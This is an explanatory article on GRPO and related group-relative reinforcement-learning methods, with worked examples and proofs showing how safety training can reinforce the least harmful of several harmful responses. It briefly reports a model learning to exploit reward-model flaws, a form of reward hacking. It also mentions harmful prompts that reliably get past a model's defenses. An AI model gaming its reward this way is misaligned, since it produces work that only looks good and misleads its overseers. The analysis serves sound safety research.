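# Why group-relative advantages cannot tell a model that every option was unacceptable

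## How a model learns from a group of its own responses

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the next word of a document well. A second stage, post-training, trains the model to follow instructions, work through problems and decline harmful requests. Part of this stage is imitation of good examples, and part is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers to a prompt, a checker or judge scores them, and the training software changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

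Since 2024, many developers have trained models by having them answer the same prompt several times and comparing each answer's score with the group's average. The best-known method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It takes little compute and works well on mathematics and code, and engineers now apply it to safety too. But because the resulting scores are relative, an answer can score above the group's average and still be wrong or harmful.

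### Policy, responses and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes generation this way, with the process ending when the model produces a stop token or reaches its length limit. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a complete response gives the probability of that response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over every response it could give to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, written π(y | x) for a response y to a prompt x. Because the draws are random, running the same prompt eight times yields eight responses. They may differ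 only in wording, or some may reach the right answer and others not.

The reward is a number for a complete response. It can come from several kinds of source, the simplest of which is a program that checks whether the response passes. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its open models, describes a training environment built from past programming olympiads. The software compiles the model's C++ solution, runs it on the problem's tests, and gives 1 for full credit and 0 for anything else. Pass-or-fail checks can also cover safety. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes tasks in which a document the model must read contains a hidden malicious instruction. A program marks the attack as resisted only if the model never makes the tool call the attacker wanted.

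Other checks give partial credit. When NVIDIA trained a model to track objects through video, the checking program returned a continuous score for how closely the model located each object, whether it detected that the object was out of view, and whether the track was complete. For work that no simple program can check, developers use a second language model as judge, often with a rubric. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek uses fixed rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it uses a rubric-guided model that reasons about the response before scoring it.

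An older source of rewards is the reward model, a network that learns to score responses from human preferences. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which people mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and training then pushes the network to give the preferred response the higher score. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes this from the pass-or-fail case by the kind of judge, which is a learned model for preferences and a program for verifiable tasks. A 0 from a test suite means that the tested code failed, while a 0 from a reward model has no such fixed meaning.

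### The policy-gradient update

Once a response has a reward, the software has to turn that single number into a change in billions of parameters. It does this using the gradient of the response's log-probability, ∇ log π(y | x), which gives the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability fastest. A small step in this direction makes the response more likely, and a small step in the opposite direction makes it less likely. The logarithm is convenient because it turns the product of token probabilities into a sum with one term per token.

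The oldest method of this family, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, multiplies the direction by the reward. For each sampled response the software computes

R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x),

averages the results over the batch, and moves the parameters a small distance that way. Responses with large rewards pull harder. Over many batches the average reward rises, which is why the method goes by the name policy gradient: the averaged step estimates the gradient of expected reward.

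The estimate is noisy. Suppose a judge marks out of ten, and on some prompt the policy usually earns an 8. A response that earns a 7 is a poor one by the policy's own standards, yet REINFORCE pushes its probability up with a weight of 7. This comes right in the long run, because the better responses get a bigger push and probabilities have to add up to one, but a single batch holds only a few responses and may miss the better ones altogether. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b, some estimate of the reward to expect on this prompt:

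(R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x).

The difference in brackets is the advantage. With a baseline of 8, the response that scored 7 has an advantage of −1, so the update now makes it less likely. A positive advantage makes a response more likely, and a response with zero advantage contributes nothing to this part of the update. As Ahmadian and colleagues note, a well-chosen baseline reduces noise in the estimate without biasing it. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the common principle behind the newer methods for language models is that reward relative to a baseline is often more useful than raw reward.

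### Replacing the value network with the group

The remaining problem is where to get the baseline. Until 2024 the usual method for language models was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, called a value network or critic, to estimate the reward to come from the prompt and the response so far. PPO uses a lot of memory. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models that it may have to hold in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy of it, the reward model and the critic.

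Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, give two reasons for dropping the critic. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a heavy load of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, since the reward model usually scores only the end of a response while the critic has to be accurate at every token along the way. Their replacement needs no training at all. For each prompt the policy produces a group of G responses, the reward source scores them, and the group's own average becomes the baseline. The advantage of response i is

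Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where rᵢ is the response's reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread. Every token in the response gets this same advantage. A sound first step in a solution that ends in a wrong answer therefore goes down along with the rest. Shao and colleagues add that comparison within a group suits reward models, which themselves learn from comparisons between responses to one prompt.

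Two further parts of GRPO come from PPO and matter less here. Clipping limits how far a batch can move the probability of any token, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The KL penalty does not depend on the rewards, and many developers of reasoning models leave it out, as Liu and colleagues do throughout their analysis. Clipping has no effect on the first update after the policy samples its responses, because the policy has not changed yet. Shao and colleagues made only one update per round of sampling. In that setting, the reward-driven part of GRPO's gradient is the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over tokens and responses.

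They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised training on mathematics. Training with GRPO on about 144,000 questions, with 64 responses to each, raised the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Later models have far exceeded those scores, but GRPO's savings in memory and computation still apply.

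### One group of eight

If the policy gives eight responses to a mathematics problem and two are correct, the checker scores those two 1 and the other six 0. The mean is 2/8, or 0.25, so each correct response is 0.75 above the mean and each incorrect one is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference, which is √0.1875, or about 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives each correct response an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the two correct responses and lowers that of the other six, weighting each correct response three times as heavily as each incorrect one. The eight advantages add up to zero because each is measured from the group's own mean.

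The same correct solution would get a different advantage in a different group, even though its reward would still be 1. If four of the eight responses were correct, each correct one would get an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one −1. If it were the only correct response, it would get +2.65 and the other seven would get −0.38 each.

Two close relatives of GRPO use the group in slightly different ways. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues took over from earlier work by Wouter Kool and colleagues, compares each response with the average of the *other* responses in its group. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right" and due to Liu and colleagues, subtracts the full group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. For the group above, the three rules give these advantages:

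| Method | Advantage of response i | Each correct response | Each incorrect response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| RLOO | reward − mean of the other seven | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| Dr. GRPO | reward − group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |

RLOO and Dr. GRPO are nearly the same rule. The RLOO advantage is always G/(G − 1) times the Dr. GRPO one, here 8/7, and a slightly smaller step size would cancel the factor. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving a response out of its own baseline makes the baseline independent of that response, which keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased.

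Dividing by the standard deviation has larger effects. Liu and colleagues object that it gives extra weight to prompts that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, because those groups have a small standard deviation. In the example, division multiplies the advantages by 2 when the group splits evenly and by 3 when there is a single success. (Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's averaging over the length of each response, which had reduced the penalty per token on long wrong answers.) With continuous rewards, if seven responses score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.51, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, the same as it gave the only correct solution among eight. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to state how confident they are, leaves out the division because it can turn small differences in reward into extreme updates.

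Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, treat the dispute as one about how to handle the standard deviation, which for right-or-wrong rewards measures how much the group disagrees. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO, a third popular variant, discards the groups in which it is zero. All three subtract a group average, and RLOO subtracts a leave-one-out version of it, so "group-relative advantage" is a fair name for all four.

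### Where developers use it now

By 2026 group-relative training was routine, at least among developers that publish their methods. It is harder to know how common it was at companies that keep their training recipes private. To build its V4 models, DeepSeek used GRPO to train specialists in separate domains, each with its own prompts and rewards, and then distilled more than ten of these teachers into a single model. NVIDIA trained several of the Nemotron 3.5 teachers in much the same way, with 16 responses to each prompt. Each update of the reasoning teacher used 256 prompts, for a total of 4,096 responses. Research papers now introduce the method as a default. *SPS* (2026), a paper on exploration in training, calls it "one of the most widely used RL algorithms for LLM training".

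GRPO was first used for mathematics and is now also used for safety training. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses it to train agents that operate software tools. Automated evaluators score each whole sequence of actions, including whether the agent used its tools safely and refused when it should have. Its authors chose GRPO partly because it needs no critic. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe GRPO as "widely used for safety alignment" and study the simplest case, in which the prompts are harmful and the reward depends only on whether the response was safe.

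On a mathematics problem of middling difficulty, some of the eight responses will be right and some wrong, and the group average separates them well. On a harmful prompt that reliably gets past a model's defenses, all eight may be harmful, as Chen and colleagues found for many of their prompts. Some may be worse than others, or the checker may give them all the same score. A person reading them would say that the model should have given none of them. But the training update uses only the advantages, which measure how far each response's score is from the average of the same eight, so it doesn't reflect that all eight were unacceptable.

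## What the update does when every response is bad

When all eight responses to a harmful prompt are harmful and the reward source gives them equal scores, the group has no effect on the policy. If the scores differ even slightly, the update makes the least harmful responses more likely.

### Equal scores

A pass-or-fail safety checker gives each of the eight harmful responses a 0. The group mean is also 0, so every advantage is zero. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is zero too, so the software typically adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If all eight responses were safe, each would score 1, the mean would be 1, and every advantage would again be zero. RLOO and Dr. GRPO give the same result. In both cases, the reward does nothing to change the policy on this prompt. That is fine if the policy already refuses, but it means the reward can't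 correct a policy that always complies.

Engineers can misread these groups too. Verma describes a first training run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model and every response in every group was wrong. In a later run, on hard competition mathematics, 70% of the steps had zero reward and zero loss. The run looked so broken that Verma ordered it stopped, although the model was learning steadily on the other steps. Verma advises logging the shares of all-wrong and all-right groups separately.

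### Unequal scores

Reward models and rubric-based judges often give graded scores, so exact ties are less common. For example, a judge might score responses from −1 to +1, with anything below zero unacceptable, and give four harmful responses −0.95, −0.93, −0.92 and −0.90. Their mean is −0.925 and their standard deviation is about 0.018. The table compares them with four good responses to another prompt.

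| Score in the harmful group | Score in the good group | Distance from own group's mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 0.90 | −0.025 | −1.39 |
| −0.93 | 0.92 | −0.005 | −0.28 |
| −0.92 | 0.93 | +0.005 | +0.28 |
| −0.90 | 0.95 | +0.025 | +1.39 |

The good group is the harmful group with 1.85 added to every score. This raises the mean by 1.85 and does not change the spread, so the two groups have identical advantages. The update raises the probability of the harmful response that scored −0.90 with the same weight it gives to the best good response. It also raises the probability of the harmful response that scored −0.92.

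None of the four harmful responses is a refusal, so no term in the update directly raises the probability of refusing. That probability may still change, since all responses depend on the same parameters. Rewarding the least bad response may also help. If it scored higher because it left out a dangerous step, reinforcing it moves the policy slightly toward safer answers, and after many such updates the policy might start to produce acceptable ones. But this only works if the differences in score reflect real differences in harm, and GRPO is especially sensitive to score differences that don't.

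### How the standard deviation magnifies small differences

Subtracting the mean removes the level of the scores, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. If the gaps in the harmful group were twenty times as wide, with scores of −0.95, −0.55, −0.35 and +0.05, the four advantages would be the same. The last response would be barely acceptable instead of slightly less harmful than the others, but its advantage would still be +1.39. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses, the division discards everything except which one scored higher, so the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the scores tie. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes the effect for groups of any size, where the division keeps the sign of every advantage and weights each group by the inverse of its spread.

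Pass-or-fail rewards limit this effect. In a group of eight responses that includes both passes and failures, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies each reward's distance from the mean by at most about three, compared with 55 for the harmful group above.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training language models to recommend items, gives an example in which the reward for a recommendation is the share of people who named that item. If a group's only success is an item that one person out of 40 named, it gets the same advantage as one that all 40 named, even though its reward is one-fortieth as large. One of the paper's training runs diverged under this scaling. Another model trained well once the researchers controlled for length, so they regard the fortyfold magnification as a worst case, not a typical outcome.

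Noise in the scores makes the problem worse. Suppose the four harmful scores are correct, but the judge adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each reading. The two middle responses are then ranked in the wrong order about 36% of the time, and the division turns either order into advantages of ordinary size. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports this problem in image generation, where reward models give nearly identical scores to similar images made from the same prompt. It calls this "illusory advantage" and finds that the image model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of producing better pictures.

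The same thing can happen when engineers add a small bonus to a pass-or-fail reward. Let the reward be 1 for success or 0 for failure, plus ε times some secondary score sᵢ, with ε set to 0.01 so that the secondary score matters little. In a group where every response fails, only the secondary term is left:

Aᵢ = (ε·sᵢ − ε·mean(s)) / (ε·std(s)) = (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s).

When every response fails, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels ε, so a term meant to count for one percent of the reward determines the whole advantage. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves this for agents that take many steps and seldom succeed, and reports that training with such added rewards can collapse. According to *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026), which builds on that work, engineers can prevent the collapse by removing the division or by dropping groups in which every response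 fails.

Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the harmful response that scored −0.90 gets an advantage of only +0.025. Removing the division is a large improvement when the scores are close together, but it doesn't help when they are far apart. If three harmful responses score −0.95 and a fourth, somewhat less harmful, scores −0.20, the fourth gets an advantage of +0.56 even without the division, though it is still unacceptable.

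### How often a group is unanimous

If rewards are pass-or-fail and each of the G responses in a group passes independently with probability p, then all of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a unanimous group is therefore p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Chance that one response passes | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
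| 0.10 or 0.90 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0 or 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The formula is symmetric, so a policy that responds safely to some harmful prompt 1% of the time and one that does so 99% of the time both produce a unanimous group of eight 92% of the time. The first policy would need about 13 groups on average to get one with both safe and harmful responses. A lone safe response in that group would get a large advantage of +2.65. *Cord* (2026) notes that this advantage grows roughly with the square root of the group size, and in a group of 64 it would be about +7.9. Training can therefore reinforce rare safe behavior if it samples enough responses, but no group size helps if the policy never responds safely.

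In July 2026 Bay and Yearick showed how the size of the update depends on the disagreement within a group. Suppose k of the G responses pass. A passing response has advantage (1 − k/G)/σ and a failing one has −(k/G)/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation. Multiply each advantage by the gradient of that response's log-probability, average over the group, and the result simplifies to

update = σ · (average gradient of passing responses − average gradient of failing responses), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

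This is called the group-standard-deviation identity. The difference in brackets gives the direction of the update, away from the failing responses and toward the passing ones, and GRPO scales it by σ. For a group of eight, σ is 0.50 with four passes, 0.33 with one, and 0 with none or eight. Dr. GRPO scales the same difference by σ², which is 0.25, 0.11 and 0 in those cases. Going from four passes to one therefore cuts GRPO's factor by a third and Dr. GRPO's by more than half, so GRPO's division by σ favors very easy and very hard prompts relative to Dr. GRPO.

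Bay and Yearick applied the formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with records of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. For groups of eight, the formula predicts that 44% of problems would produce a unanimous group, and drawing groups from the recorded attempts gave 43%. The prediction falls to 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64. Bay and Yearick treat the 11.2% of problems at the two extremes as providing no training signal at any group size. This is slightly overstated, because a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts has about an even chance of going unsolved in 64.

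These figures describe a fixed model. During training, the share can rise because the model is improving. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, *PAPO* (2026) found that the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, while accuracy leveled off. Bay and Yearick saw a similar rise in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, mostly because more groups became all correct. In safety training, the share could likewise rise because the policy now refuses reliably or because it has settled into complying, and the share alone doesn't show which.

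### A bias that depends on difficulty

Unanimous groups also affect how to interpret the advantages in mixed groups. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, first posted in January 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues start from the advantage a response would have if the trainer knew p, the policy's true pass rate on the prompt. This advantage is the reward minus p. GRPO estimates p with the group's pass rate, and they ask whether this estimate is right on average in the groups that produce an update.

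It isn't. If the policy passes a prompt less than one time in eight, any mixed group of eight overstates its pass rate, because the group must contain at least one success. More generally, the average pass rate among mixed groups is

(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G).

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, this comes to 0.176. On hard prompts the baseline is too high, so advantages are too low on average and correct responses get too little credit. On easy prompts the baseline is too low, so wrong responses get too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias, but larger groups reduce it.

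The current version of the paper limits the claim to mixed groups. Over all groups, the baseline is right on average. In the example, the 57% of groups that are mixed have an average baseline of 0.176, and the 43% that are all wrong have a baseline of 0, so the overall average is 0.1, the true baseline. In an all-wrong group, the true baseline would have given each response an advantage of −0.1, a small push downward. The group average removes that push, and the wrong responses in mixed groups get a larger penalty instead. Whether this is a bias depends on whether one counts the groups that produce no update.

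Yang and colleagues tested a correction that compares each group's pass rate with a running estimate of the model's overall pass rate. On prompts that look hard by this measure, it gives more weight to correct responses and less to wrong ones, and on easy prompts it does the reverse. Adding it to GRPO raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.6 to 52.5 for the 8-billion-parameter version. On MATH500, one of the five, the smaller model gained 3.4 points on the hardest problems and changed little on easier ones.

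A direct check of the bias gave weaker support. Yang and colleagues took prompts with one correct response out of eight and sampled 128 responses to each. The pass rate was below one in eight for 24 of 50 prompts from one dataset and 15 of 50 from another, so the small group had not overstated the pass rate for most of these prompts. The benchmark gains are good evidence that rare successes deserve more weight, but they don't show that the bias is the reason. The correction also multiplies existing advantages, so it has no effect on a group whose advantages are all zero.

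### Discarding unanimous groups

The most widely used way to handle unanimous groups is to discard them. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) named this technique dynamic sampling. The software samples a group of answers for each prompt and drops the prompt from the batch if the answers are all correct or all wrong. It keeps drawing more prompts until the batch is full.

Dropping these groups removes no learning signal, since their advantages were already zero. Leaving them in the batch makes the update smaller and noisier. If 200 of 512 prompts give unanimous groups, only 312 contribute, and that number keeps falling as the model masters more prompts. Yu and colleagues added dynamic sampling as the last of several changes to a 32-billion-parameter model's training, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 42 to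 50. That was the largest gain from any one change, though the order of the changes may have affected it.

The extra sampling takes more computation. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for Chinese school mathematics, records three to nine times as many samples per batch. But Yu and colleagues found that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer steps.

Gan, Li and colleagues argue in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) that the filter also distorts what the model learns. With a pass rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, filtering multiplies the average advantage of wrong responses by 1.92 and leaves that of correct responses almost unchanged. The arithmetic is right, but the increase arises because the average before filtering included the zeros from all-wrong groups. The filter doesn't alter any advantage in the groups it keeps, where the positive and negative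 values still cancel. Gan and colleagues' remedy is to double the advantage of correct responses when fewer than half the group is correct. This did raise average accuracy by about five points over the best of three other methods, which again suggests that rare successes deserve more weight.

For safety training, the larger concern is which prompts the filter removes. It drops prompts that the policy always refuses or always complies with, and replaces them with prompts that get mixed results. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that in mathematics, hard prompts usually yield no signal at a fixed group size, so the filter steers training toward problems of medium difficulty. Among harmful prompts, the hard ones are those the policy most reliably complies with. If engineers monitor only the batches that remain after filtering, they will not see those failures. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes drawing more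 responses for harder prompts. If 1% of the policy's responses to a prompt are safe, going from 8 responses to 64 raises the chance of a mixed group from 8% to 47%.

Dynamic sampling has a safety benefit, provided that it filters groups by their number of correct answers. The reward in DAPO is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a further penalty of up to 1 for excessive length. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and one gets the full length penalty, seven score −1 and the eighth scores −2. GRPO would then give each of the seven an advantage of +0.38, but DAPO discards the group because it contains no correct answers.

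But some implementations let the engineer choose which score the filter uses. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* examines the case where that score is the combined reward instead of correctness. The eight wrong answers can then have different scores, so the filter can keep them, and they enter the update with what the paper calls phantom advantages. A safety filter that discards any group with no acceptable response would prevent the update from promoting the least harmful of eight harmful responses, but the policy would remain just as likely to produce each of them.

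## Why subtracting a constant leaves the expected update unchanged

Not subtracting the group's average would leave the problem in place, because the expected update is the same with or without a baseline. Plain REINFORCE uses the raw reward, so a harmful response that scores −0.90 gets a weight of −0.90, and the update pushes it down however bad the other responses were. This changes the update in any one batch, but the difference averages to zero over all the batches the policy could have produced. The level of the rewards has no effect on the expected update in any method that follows the gradient of expected reward on a prompt, so the problem is not specific to GRPO.

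### The proof

Take one prompt x, and let b be any number that does not depend on which response the policy draws. The expected update is

Σ π(y | x) · (R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x),

where the sum runs over every possible response y. The baseline's share of this is −b times the sum of π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x). The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so π · ∇ log π is simply ∇π, and

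Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0.

Probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are, so no change of parameters can lower them all at once. The baseline's contribution to the expected update is therefore zero for any constant b and any kind of model.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward dates back to REINFORCE. Ahmadian and colleagues credit Williams's 1992 paper with a baseline equal to the running average of all rewards so far in training. The general condition, given by Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Shrinking the Variance*, is that each response's baseline must be independent of that response. RLOO meets this condition, and subtracting the full group mean gives the same expected update up to a constant factor.

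The baseline can also include rewards from other prompts. Zeng and colleagues blend the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt with the average reward on the rest of the batch, and give the batch average more weight when the prompt's average is noisy. Eight wrong answers to one problem would then get small negative advantages instead of zeros. The expected update is still the same, because the changes this makes to individual updates cancel over repeated sampling.

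### Three options, one of them rare

The cancellation is easier to see in a policy with only a few options. Treat each complete response as a single option k with a score θₖ, called a logit, and let the softmax function turn the logits into probabilities:

πₖ = exp(θₖ) / Σ exp(θⱼ).

Raising θₖ slightly changes log πₖ at the rate 1 − πₖ, and changes the log-probability of every other option at the rate −πₖ. Weighting these rates by each option's probability and reward gives the expected change to option k's logit:

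πₖ·rₖ·(1 − πₖ) − πₖ·Σ_{j≠k} πⱼ·rⱼ = πₖ · (rₖ − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, build their analysis on this formula. The average reward appears in it although nobody subtracted a baseline. Adding 100 to every reward also adds 100 to r̄, and the difference stays the same. The other factor, πₖ, means that a rare option's logit moves slowly however good the option is.

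Suppose a policy answers a harmful prompt in one of three ways, with an average reward of −0.958. The last column shows the expected change for a step size of one.

| Option | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Expected change to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response A | 0.600 | −1.0 | −0.042 | −0.025 |
| Less harmful response B | 0.399 | −0.9 | +0.058 | +0.023 |
| Refusal | 0.001 | +1.0 | +1.958 | +0.002 |

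These figures contain no sampling error. Even with perfect information about all three options, the update raises B's logit about twelve times as much as the refusal's, and B gains more than 99.9% of the probability that A loses.

Under plain REINFORCE, B's logit rises on average even though B's raw reward is −0.9. When the policy samples B, the update pushes B down, which contributes −0.216 to the expected change in its logit. When the policy samples A, the update pushes A down harder and the other options gain what A loses, which contributes +0.239 to B. The rare refusals subtract 0.0004, leaving the same +0.023 as in the table.

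Mei and colleagues prove that the exact gradient eventually brings a policy to its best option. The time this takes depends on how improbable the best option becomes in the meantime. In this example, following the exact gradient in small steps first cuts the refusal's probability to about 0.00055, a little over half its starting value. By then A is down to about 2% and B is up to about 98%. The refusal's probability falls because B's logit grows, which lowers the probability of every other option. A condition that Mei and colleagues derive for three options implies that the refusal's probability can no longer fall once the refusal is at least 2.6% as likely as A, but it starts only 0.17% as likely.

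Real training uses samples, and only about one in 125 groups of eight contains at least one refusal. In the other groups, the only signal for the update is that B scores higher than A.

### What an absolute score can change on one prompt

Because a constant drops out, whether A and B both scored below zero does not by itself affect the expected update. An absolute standard can affect it only by changing the differences between rewards. If the judge gives every unacceptable response the same −1, the expected changes become about −0.0012 for A, −0.0008 for B and +0.0020 for the refusal. Both harmful responses now become less likely, and the refusal's probability rises without a temporary drop.

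But the push on the refusal is hardly any larger than before, because it is still proportional to a probability of 0.001. Raising the reward for refusing from +1 to +10 would make the expected push more than five times as large. Under GRPO, it would make almost no difference, because a single high score in a group of eight can't get an advantage above +2.65, and the refusal already gets nearly that. An absolute score can therefore stop training from rewarding the milder harm, but it can't supply refusals that the policy hardly ever samples.

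### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers the average update over fresh samples from the current policy, with rewards that depend only on the response. When training departs from these conditions, the choice of baseline affects the update. GRPO still cannot use the overall reward level, because that level cancels out of its advantages in every batch, not just on average.

With finite samples, early luck can compound because each update changes the policy that produces the next samples. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that two baselines with the same expected update and the same noise can lead a policy to different final choices. Small groups also weaken GRPO's update on hard prompts. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a 5% pass rate, groups of eight give an average update 54% as large as very large groups do. Reaching 95% of the large-group size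 takes 69 responses per group, compared with 11 at a 50% pass rate.

Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the responses come from an older policy μ rather than the current policy π, and the sum in the proof is no longer zero. For the softmax policy, adding a constant c to every reward now changes logit k by c · (μₖ − πₖ), unless the software corrects for the difference between the policies. A positive constant pulls the policy back toward the old one, and a negative constant pushes it further away. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes how, when rewards are +1 and −1, the negative examples can push the logits toward minus infinity until the model breaks down, if there are no safeguards.

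Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, work out which updates on old data at least leave the best policy unchanged. One kind weights each complete response by how much more or less likely it has become since it was sampled, but these weights are extremely noisy for long responses. The other kind adds a KL penalty and requires a specific baseline, which the average of the penalized rewards provides. Shifting that baseline by a constant changes what the policy learns, and they use this to make the policy more cautious about responses that the old data barely cover.

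Clipping has separate limits for raising and lowering a token's probability. The sign of the advantage determines which limit applies, so a baseline that turns positive advantages negative also changes which token updates clipping removes. The effect may be small. In simulations for *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, clipped training with up to eight passes over each batch ended close to where the theory without clipping predicted.

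Dividing by the standard deviation does change the objective. Bay and Yearick explain that, for pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, GRPO maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the pass rate p. Both rise with p, so the goal on a single prompt is the same, but the division changes how much weight each prompt gets. A small gain in pass rate raises the objective about five times as much at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5.

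When rewards are graded, dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the balance between options on one prompt. In the three-option example, a group that contains both A and B but no refusal has a standard deviation of at most 0.05, so the division multiplies its advantages by 20 or more. A group with one refusal has a standard deviation of about 0.65, so its advantages are multiplied by only about 1.5. GRPO therefore favors B even more than the exact gradient does.

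The baseline proof holds whether or not prompts share parameters. The softmax formula, however, assumes a separate adjustable logit for every option on every prompt, whereas a language model computes its logits from shared parameters. Reinforcing refusals on one harmful prompt can therefore make them more likely on another where the policy has never sampled one. Reinforcing a mildly harmful answer can also make similar answers more likely on other prompts. The three-option example leaves out both effects, so it shows only how training on a prompt changes the policy's responses to that same prompt.

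The proof fails when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. For example, some developers add a bonus for responses that differ from their siblings, to keep a model's answers varied. Each response then affects its siblings' rewards, and through them its own baseline. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* shows that the true gradient would add a response's full effect on its siblings' rewards to its credit, whereas GRPO subtracts 1/(G − 1) of that effect. In groups of two, a bonus for the distance between the responses cancels out.

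The paper tests this on opinion-survey questions where the model should reproduce the spread of human answers. GRPO with two samples per question raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while an estimator with the correct credit lowered it to 0.08. A judge that scores safety by comparing the responses in a group would also violate the proof's conditions.

### The objective that GRPO optimizes

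Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, ask where GRPO would settle if training ran until the policy stopped changing. They ignore clipping and keep the KL penalty, whose strength is β. The final policy then satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − (P(y) − P̄)/β),

where π_ref is the reference policy, P(y) is the advantage that response y can expect in a group drawn from the final policy, and P̄ is the average of P over that policy. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the corresponding result is

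π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

Neither formula depends on the level of the rewards. In the RLHF formula, adding a constant to every reward multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. In groups of two, P(y) is the chance that y scores higher than the other response minus the chance that it scores lower, so GRPO's final policy depends only on which response scores higher, while the RLHF policy also depends on the size of the gap.

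For example, suppose two harmful responses score −1.00 and −0.99, the reference policy gives the milder one 40% of the time, and β is 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in a widely used training library. The RLHF formula raises the milder response's probability to 46%. The GRPO formula raises it to about 98% for groups of two, the same as if the scores had been −1 and +1, and to above 99.9% for very large groups. Without the division by the standard deviation, the reward part of the objective is ordinary expected reward multiplied by 1 − 1/G.

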